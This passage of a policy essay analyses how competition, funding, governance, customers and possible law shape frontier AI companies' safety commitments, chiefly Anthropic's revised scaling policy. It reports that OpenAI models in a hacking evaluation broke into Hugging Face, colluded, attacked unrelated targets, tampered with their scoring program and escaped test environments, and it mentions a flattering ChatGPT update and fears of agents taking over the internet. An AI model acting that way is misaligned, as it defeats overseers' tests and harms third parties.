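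Comparing the Accord's six signatories with Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, can help show whether it changed what companies did. If the signatories hire auditors and meet their other deadlines, and Microsoft and Amazon take no similar steps, the Accord will be a plausible cause. However, two companies make a very small comparison group, and either might copy the signatories. OpenAI had also given four outside groups access before the December deadlines existed, so a new auditor there would be a smaller change than at a company that had none.

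To measure the commitments' effect, someone would have to record now which outside tests, monitoring teams and safeguards each of the eight companies had on 29 September, and repeat tests like Gray Swan's on every new model. The most useful entry would be a release that a company delayed or altered because of what its auditor found, along with its original launch date.

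## How competition weakens commitments or spreads them

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough. It said it couldn't keep such a promise alone while its rivals continued development. Seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival laboratories agreed the same day.

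### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model became too capable for its existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to stop until they were adequate.

Anthropic's promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought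 the promise was unconditional.

Before version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but reserved the right to relax them if rivals didn't do the same. It now promises less and will add more if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights from theft by governments was Anthropic's own commitment and is now a recommendation for the whole industry. The company kept every safeguard it was already using, so no product on sale became less protected.

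### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Amodei and the board unanimously approved the change to the pledge.

In its policy, Anthropic expands on Kaplan's argument. It says the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so one company's pause may not reduce it. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The careful companies would then be in the position of the firm in the two-company game that keeps the rule while its rival drops it.

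Anthropic also hoped in 2023 that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the test results were ambiguous and so unlikely to persuade anyone, and Anthropic complained that governments were putting competitiveness and growth first.

Williams and Freund describe another fault in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to do so. Without that penalty, the company can more easily admit that a model is dangerous.

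The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same claim, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The argument also leaves out the pressure that Anthropic's progress puts on other developers.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund report some critics' complaints that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was more binding than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have hurt the company so much that outsiders would have had to take its warning seriously. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect.

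They still came to accept the change after a negative first reaction. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred a third option, dropping the promise and explaining why. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause anyway.

Anthropic withdrew its promise rather than breaking it, since by its own account the situation that would have required a pause had not arisen. That is little comfort to anyone who was relying on the promise. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped this one because it could see that situation coming. One board member, quoted by Semafor, wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which gives up the protection Ulysses wanted against changing his mind.

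Candour is better than a promise Anthropic can't keep, because people who know that it may not stop can press for a law instead of counting on a pause that never comes. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also have made smaller promises whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level of capability.

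Anthropic made some new promises in exchange. It publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff can use. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

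### What Anthropic must do when rivals act

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has three clauses about competitors. It took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Two of the clauses apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one year, probably because AI is doing the research.

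| Clause | What triggers it | What Anthropic must do | What it must know about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while the lead lasts | How good their unreleased models are |
| Competitors with strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can | Which companies are close, and how well each one controls its risks |
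| General improvement | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | How well the safeguard works and what it costs |

The clauses leave a gap where the race is most dangerous. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals will all have highly capable models by the spring, and one rival has hardly any safeguards. The first clause doesn't apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second doesn't because one careless company is enough to rule it out. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay under any of the three clauses, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases they don't cover.

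The first clause is also hard to trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026, and neither can see what the other is training. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgment. That judgment may be biased, because Anthropic would have to slow down if it found that it had a large lead.

Outside evaluators might supply some of the missing information. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its agreements with the two companies allowed it to tell each whether the other had a strong safety argument, the second clause would be more likely to work. The clause would still require evidence about every other company near the frontier of AI development.

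Under the Preparedness Framework it updated in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

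OpenAI's trigger is easier to observe than Anthropic's because it depends on what a rival has released, not on what it has in its laboratory. But it also makes how careful OpenAI has to be depend partly on the least careful company. Anthropic's clauses only add duties, but to a shorter list than the company had before February.

Google DeepMind's framework had a vaguer equivalent in 2025. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It did not say what would trigger a change or what it would do before making one.

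Escape clauses seem to have spread too. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its version in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. The companies may have copied each other, or each may have anticipated the same problem.

### Less time for testing

A company under competitive pressure can keep a promise to test its models but test them badly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, the company's 2023 model, said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, and a short test isn't necessarily a poor one, but automated tests mostly find problems that someone has already thought to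 look for.

The most serious known case came in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had caused the breach, which Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The agents worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to tamper with the program that scored them.

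Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that, weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes the opening of a *New York Times* report of 29 September. According to the report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

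The *Times* had seen the messages, so this is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, although the account of what the company did next comes from the employees. It shows that the company put a release date ahead of a safety warning, but not that a particular rival was the reason for the date. A company with no competitors can also be impatient, but it loses much less by delaying because its customers have nowhere else to go.

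OpenAI's models escaped during a test of their hacking ability, a kind of test the company had promised to run under the 2023 White House commitments. The commitments don't specify how securely a company must run the test, so a hurried test met their wording as well as a careful one would have. At least one other company's models also escaped from a test that summer.

### How safety practices spread

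In early 2026, Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months, and that some companies have since added biological weapons filters that resemble its own classifiers.

Anthropic published its framework first, but that doesn't prove that the other companies copied it. OpenAI published its framework three months later, in December 2023, with the same basic design of thresholds and matching safeguards. But METR had been promoting that design to the whole industry, and the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic, days before the Seoul commitments. Most of the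 other companies published theirs close to the deadline set by those commitments.

Government requests therefore explain the timing of most frameworks better than imitation does, though imitation probably explains more of their content. Companies that had promised to write a framework by February 2025 could start from Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund say many did.

Shared risk is a strong alternative to imitation as an explanation for the spread of biological filters. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its classifiers in place, OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent. The two companies' models had become useful to biologists at about the same time, so both had reason to fear the same kind of attack. Anthropic's example would still have helped, because it showed that a company could run such filters at a bearable cost and keep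 selling the model. Anthropic had also published the research, which saved its rivals some of the work.

Amodei (2026) believes that recruiting also spreads good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

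This is plausible, because a few hundred researchers are worth a great deal to these companies. In the two-company game, attracting talent through safety would lower c, what a company loses by keeping the rule. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates for jobs at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not these swayed them.

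Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic competes on capability as well as safety. It has to stay near the front for its example to influence rivals, and staying there pushes them to build more powerful systems faster. If its safety practices fall well short of what such systems need, as Mowshowitz believes, then spreading them doesn't make up for the extra speed. Amodei accepts this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody knows.

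Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with much the same access as its employees, are the clearest recent example of one company following another. In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Four outside groups were starting work at OpenAI by mid-November. OpenAI had other reasons, above all the Hugging Face breach and the White House Accord's call for outside audits, but it publicly accepted the idea within days of Anthropic's offer and before the Accord existed.

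A company loses few customers by using evaluators, frameworks and filters, but it could lose nearly all of them by keeping a promise to pause. Of these commitments, Anthropic gave up the promise to pause.

### The call to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

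Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic would do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included China. Amodei wanted training to continue, but slowly enough for companies to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

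Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct.

Sceptics noted that the companies gave up nothing by agreeing in public. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

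A company in front has an interest in a rule that keeps all companies in their present order. That explains Amodei's position better than Altman's or Musk's, since their companies would be agreeing to stay behind. They may have feared stricter legislation, because members of Congress were demanding action before the November elections and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Or they may have been frightened by what had happened in July, as Amodei said he was.

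Amodei also argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Anthropic had made the same argument in February about competing companies rather than countries. The limit is open to dispute because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is.

By early December, the companies had done more about evaluators than about the pace of AI development. The White House Accord came 17 days after the essay and sets no limit on pace. Altman had said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety, while Amodei thought some kinds of joint slowdown would need government help. In October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15,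 2027* (2026).

Anthropic then slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its newest model by six weeks because the filters against misuse weren't good enough for a model that capable, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company also limited employees' use of a new model while it improved its monitoring, and planned to try waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors.

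Anthropic held back a finished model for safety reasons, with no rival bound to do the same, which is evidence against the view that it gave up on restraint in February. But the planned delay is six weeks, far more limited than the open-ended pause its old policy implied, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month, so it had a new product to sell in the meantime. Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. If OpenAI or Google releases a stronger model before then, waiting will hurt Anthropic commercially more than it did when he announced the delay.

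## Funding, customers and the number of rivals

Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after its shares began trading. Its new shareholders couldn't vote against the delay, and Anthropic already had their money. Large customers and suppliers have more direct ways than shareholders to influence a release. Companies that haven't signed any safety commitments can also sell the kind of product that a more careful company withholds.

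### What the money has to pay for

Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering (IPO) and another $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Before these sales it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's disclosure of its finances and risks to investors.

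All this money would cover only about a third of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing power, and the rest will have to come from sales or more investors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts those commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. According to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), a draft from September had shown $518 billion, most of which the company couldn't cancel.

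Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations.

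Anthropic therefore isn't short of cash. The pressure on its release schedule comes from fixed bills and customers who can leave. Mills reports that some of its computing contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing one payment could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements and cut off its access to computing power.

Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. This was slow by the company's standards, and it is a mild example of what happens when a company's models fall behind. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, but also to a safeguard, Fable's rule on keeping users' data.

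These figures allow a rough estimate of what a six-week delay costs. Suppose revenue would otherwise grow by another 45% to $24.4 billion in the next quarter, and that all of this growth depends on the new model. If the growth comes six weeks late, revenue is

$24.4 billion × 1.45^(−6/13) = $20.5 billion,

because a quarter has 13 weeks. The delay costs about $3.8 billion, or 3% of what Anthropic had just raised. The true cost is probably lower, since some growth comes from models already on sale, unless a rival uses the six weeks to win customers who never return.

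A large cash reserve lets a company afford a delay of a few weeks, but commitments of $750 billion make an open-ended pause very hard to survive. Fundraising may also affect timing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading and announced the delay to its next model afterwards. A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to launch a product before announcing a delay, though the timing doesn't prove that this was Anthropic's motive.

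OpenAI is under similar pressure. In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimated in July that the two companies together had annual recurring revenue of about $100 billion. They also mentioned a report that OpenAI had postponed its own share offering until 2027. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though the company later gave investors a lower spending target. Until it goes public, OpenAI has to persuade private investors to keep funding it, and the easiest way to do that is to release a strong new model.

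Anthropic tells investors in a filing that speed and safety may conflict. According to Mills, the company says that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models and that these models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow development.

### What investors can't demand

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026; Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

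| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

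Anthropic's public shareholders can't replace the board or force it to release a model. They can sell their shares, which makes the next fundraising more expensive and reduces the value of employees' pay. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public duties. Anthropic ultimately sold the shares above the expected price range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

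Those duties come from its status as a public benefit corporation. The directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A board that delays a model can point to this duty if shareholders complain about lost profit. But the duty doesn't require a delay, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not people harmed by a model.

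The share structure protects Anthropic from outside investors, but the founders still have a financial stake in the decision. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave them with about $4 billion.

The trustees have no financial stake, so they can more easily accept a costly delay. Their chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

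The Trust's power has also been weaker in practice than on paper. In early October it had the right to elect four of seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left it with three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't check exactly how it could be dissolved.

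OpenAI's rules are stricter on safety and security. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and initially owned about 26% of its shares. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A Foundation committee can halt a release. However, the two boards had nearly the same members at the time, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves.

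OpenAI's history also shows that formal power may give a board little real control. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that the company's non-profit board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and that he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to fire him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff, many of whom were hoping to sell shares in a planned deal.

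Anthropic's employees might push the other way. According to Nolan, the company warns investors that staff who joined for its safety mission could leave if they think it isn't living up to that mission. But they now also own shares with a public price, so an employee who objects to a release may be opposing something that would increase their own savings.

Sharma (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should ask whether Anthropic would keep the power to pause a release after missing a revenue target. November's delay didn't test this, because Anthropic had just raised an enormous amount of money. A similar delay after two bad quarters would be much better evidence.

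### Whether buyers pay for safety

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue, roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Any one of them could ask for a safeguard and expect Anthropic to take the request seriously. The Accord's signatories face no comparable loss of revenue if they ignore its terms.

Large customers mainly want reliable answers and control over their data. What they want can conflict with a safeguard that protects other people, as it did with Fable's data rule.

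Anthropic also loses money when it enforces its own rules. According to Nolan, it estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Over nine months of sales, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A company that looked less carefully for violations could have kept those customers longer.

How easily buyers switch matters as much as what they ask for. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of businesses had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. If that still holds, a firm that briefly delays a release should lose few business customers. But Anthropic's weak third quarter suggests that these customers may have become less patient, or that they send more new work to a rival without cancelling anything.

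Governments can include safety requirements in their contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents such as acceptable use policies and model cards from suppliers of language models. A supplier that wants a federal contract has to provide them, whether or not it has signed a voluntary safety commitment.

But the American government has also punished a company for keeping a limit on its product. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*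 (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, though it said its contract had similar limits. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also expects that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

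Still, Anthropic seems to have been able to afford the refusal. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Nobody knows how much faster it would have grown with federal customers. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have had to give in.

### Why insurers have had little influence

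An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to demand safeguards, as the nuclear industry's insurer does when it considers INPO's grades. That reason disappears if the insurer excludes the risk, and many insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued forms effective January 2026 that let insurers exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies.

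A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 to insure AI agents whose makers pass an audit against its standard. The audit requirement could improve ordinary business products, which fail often enough for an insurer to estimate a price. But Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophe.

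Without insurance, a developer has to pay claims itself, which can make it more careful. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over its models' attack on Hugging Face. But a company can lose only what it owns, and victims bear any losses beyond that, so neither lawsuits nor premiums make the company take full account of the worst outcomes.

### Products that earn from attention

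Consumers can push firms to make products less safe because they often enjoy what is bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their impulses. Some expert testers had felt that something was wrong with the model's behaviour, but OpenAI went ahead because users in trials liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

A business that buys a coding assistant wants the job finished and usually loses money if the assistant wastes time, whereas a companion app earns more when people keep talking. ChatGPT falls somewhere in between. OpenAI began testing advertisements there in early 2026, which gives the company a reason to want longer visits, though it says it doesn't optimise for time spent.

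Joint commitments contain little about flattery or emotional dependence, possibly because limiting them would affect more paying customers. Limits on biological weapons affect few of those customers, but a chatbot that told people to log off would affect nearly all of them. Character.AI made that kind of change only after several lawsuits.

### Large companies outside the Accord

Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each can follow the others' launches, read their safety reports and hire their former staff. This makes a breach easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of firms. A few executives can also agree on a text quickly. According to reports cited in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg came up with the White House Accord and circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support. The talks that led to it had begun only the week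 before.

Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and both develop their own models, so they could skip audits and offer lower prices or earlier launches. The advantage is small for now, because hiring an auditor costs a signatory little compared with its computing bill. It would grow if the signatories agreed to slow down, and such an agreement would probably collapse unless Microsoft and Amazon joined.

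Both companies also profit from the signatories. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, and all three own shares in Anthropic. In the two-company game, partial ownership makes cheating less attractive. Suppose company A owns 10% of company B. If A cheats, B loses 20 in sales and suffers 15 in expected harm, so A loses 3.5 through its shares, and its gain from cheating falls from 15 to 11.5.

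That reduction wouldn't be enough to make A keep the rule, and most real stakes have a weaker effect. In November, Anthropic privately sold less than 2% of the company to seven buyers. Five of them make chips or memory and earn more the faster Anthropic expands. They have no votes and no financial reason to ask for a slower pace.

### How long a company can withhold a capability

Open-weight developers are harder to bring into an agreement, since anyone can run their models and many of the best models come from China. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six.

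Suppose a company holds back a new capability for D months, and an open-weight developer needs G months to match it. The delay keeps the capability from the public for whichever period is shorter:

time gained = min(D, G).

If the gap G is three months, a six-week delay gains the full six weeks. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the general public for about two months, which also fits within the gap. But a company that withheld a model for a year would gain only three months. For the other nine, it would lose sales while people used the same ability elsewhere, perhaps with no safeguards.

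However, the gap depends on the capability. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking, about twice Raschka's overall figure. A company deciding whether to withhold a dangerous skill should therefore look at the gap for that skill, not the gap in average scores across many benchmarks.

Withholding a model may also widen the gap, because open-weight developers can train their models on a rival's answers only if they can use the rival's model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Kimi's developer Moonshot, of doing this kind of training on a large scale. Raschka measured the gap from models already on sale, so three months may be too low for a withheld model.

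A three-month delay does more against hacking than against biological weapons, unless governments use the time to prepare vaccines or control the sale of dangerous materials. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, and a security team can find and repair many software flaws in three months. The world can't reduce its vulnerability to a new virus that quickly.

The case for a permanent promise by one company is weaker once an equally capable model is available for download, because the company's restraint then protects few people and its customers can switch to that model. A promise to delay for a fixed period, with a stated plan for that time, would be easier to keep and might achieve nearly as much.

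### When a supplier sets the rules

Hollywood's studios could enforce their code because they owned the cinemas. AI companies depend on cloud providers, chip makers, app stores and payment companies to reach customers, and any of these can refuse to deal with a firm, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment.

In spring 2025, payment companies objected to sexual material on Civitai, a website where people share models for making images. Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content in April, but its card processor still dropped it in May. That month the site banned models designed to imitate real people, which people had often used to make non-consensual pornography. Civitai cited new laws as well as payment companies for the second ban, so the April ban is the clearer example of the payment companies' influence.

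Payment companies made a small website change its product within weeks, with no vote, treaty or court case, which is faster than almost anything voluntary commitments have achieved. But the companies were protecting themselves from scandal and legal trouble, and they are unlikely to have an opinion on whether a model can help design a virus. Users could also still run the banned models on their own computers.

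Cloud companies are better placed to judge frontier models because they employ people who build such models. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft required an independent audit before selling a model through their marketplaces, Anthropic would risk nearly half its revenue by refusing. But the three also compete with Anthropic, and could use the requirement to keep its models off the market while selling their own.

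Anthropic's computing suppliers have contracts under which they could cut it off if it breaks certain terms. The terms Mills describes concern payment. A supplier could add safety terms, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and losing access to chips would be a far larger penalty than any sanction in the Accord. But a chip maker that imposed such terms alone might lose the order to one that didn't, which is the same problem AI developers already have with one another.

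### Who pays the people who check

The Frontier Model Forum depends on fees from its member companies, which also supply its leadership. This makes it poorly suited to accusing a member of breaking its commitments, though it is a reasonable place to share technical methods. In October 2023, its four founders and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Anthropic's sales alone, at their third-quarter rate, now exceed that amount every hour and a half.

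METR has a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It relies mainly on donations. Gray Swan sells security services and has run contests sponsored by some of the companies it ranks. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, one of the four groups now assessing OpenAI from the inside. OpenAI could respond to harsh criticism from Goodfire by pointing to its rival's stake, while outsiders might wonder whether a gentle assessment reflected Goodfire's fear of losing access.

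Donations don't remove these ties completely. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment in Anthropic, which received the best grade in the institute's index. Independent experts set the grades, and other studies also put Anthropic near the top, so there is no particular reason to doubt the grade. But money from AI companies will probably become more important to the field. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth some $70 billion at the offering price, into its Public Benefit Fund. Even a small part of that could pay for more safety research than most existing donors do, and the recipients would benefit when Anthropic's share price rose.

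An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can affect their reports. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a different system. An outside body chose each factory's auditor at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

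Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model is safe, and choosing auditors at random works only if enough of them are competent. Perhaps only a few groups can assess a frontier model. Under the December deadlines, each company hires its own auditors. Even with these limits, the Accord's signatories could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditors and check a sample of their work.

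## How the prospect of law gives commitments force

Nobody can currently make the Accord's signatories pay into a common fund for auditors, but Congress could pass a law requiring it. A company that expects a strict law may accept a milder rule now to try to prevent that law, so the prospect of a law can influence products before one passes.

### Volunteering just enough

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) modelled this bargain for companies that pollute. Some industries had already described it openly. An official of the American appliance makers' association, for instance, thought the only way to avoid regulation was to move faster than the government.

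The model has three stages. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public sees this and decides whether to campaign for a law, which means paying to organise and then to lobby, while the companies lobby against it. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules result. Because they can foresee the campaign, they volunteer the smallest amount that makes it not worth its cost. In simplified form, the public stays at home when

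U(v) ≥ U(v + r) − m − f,

where U is the value the public gets from a given level of protection, v is the voluntary level, r is what a law would add, m is the cost of lobbying and f is the cost of organising.

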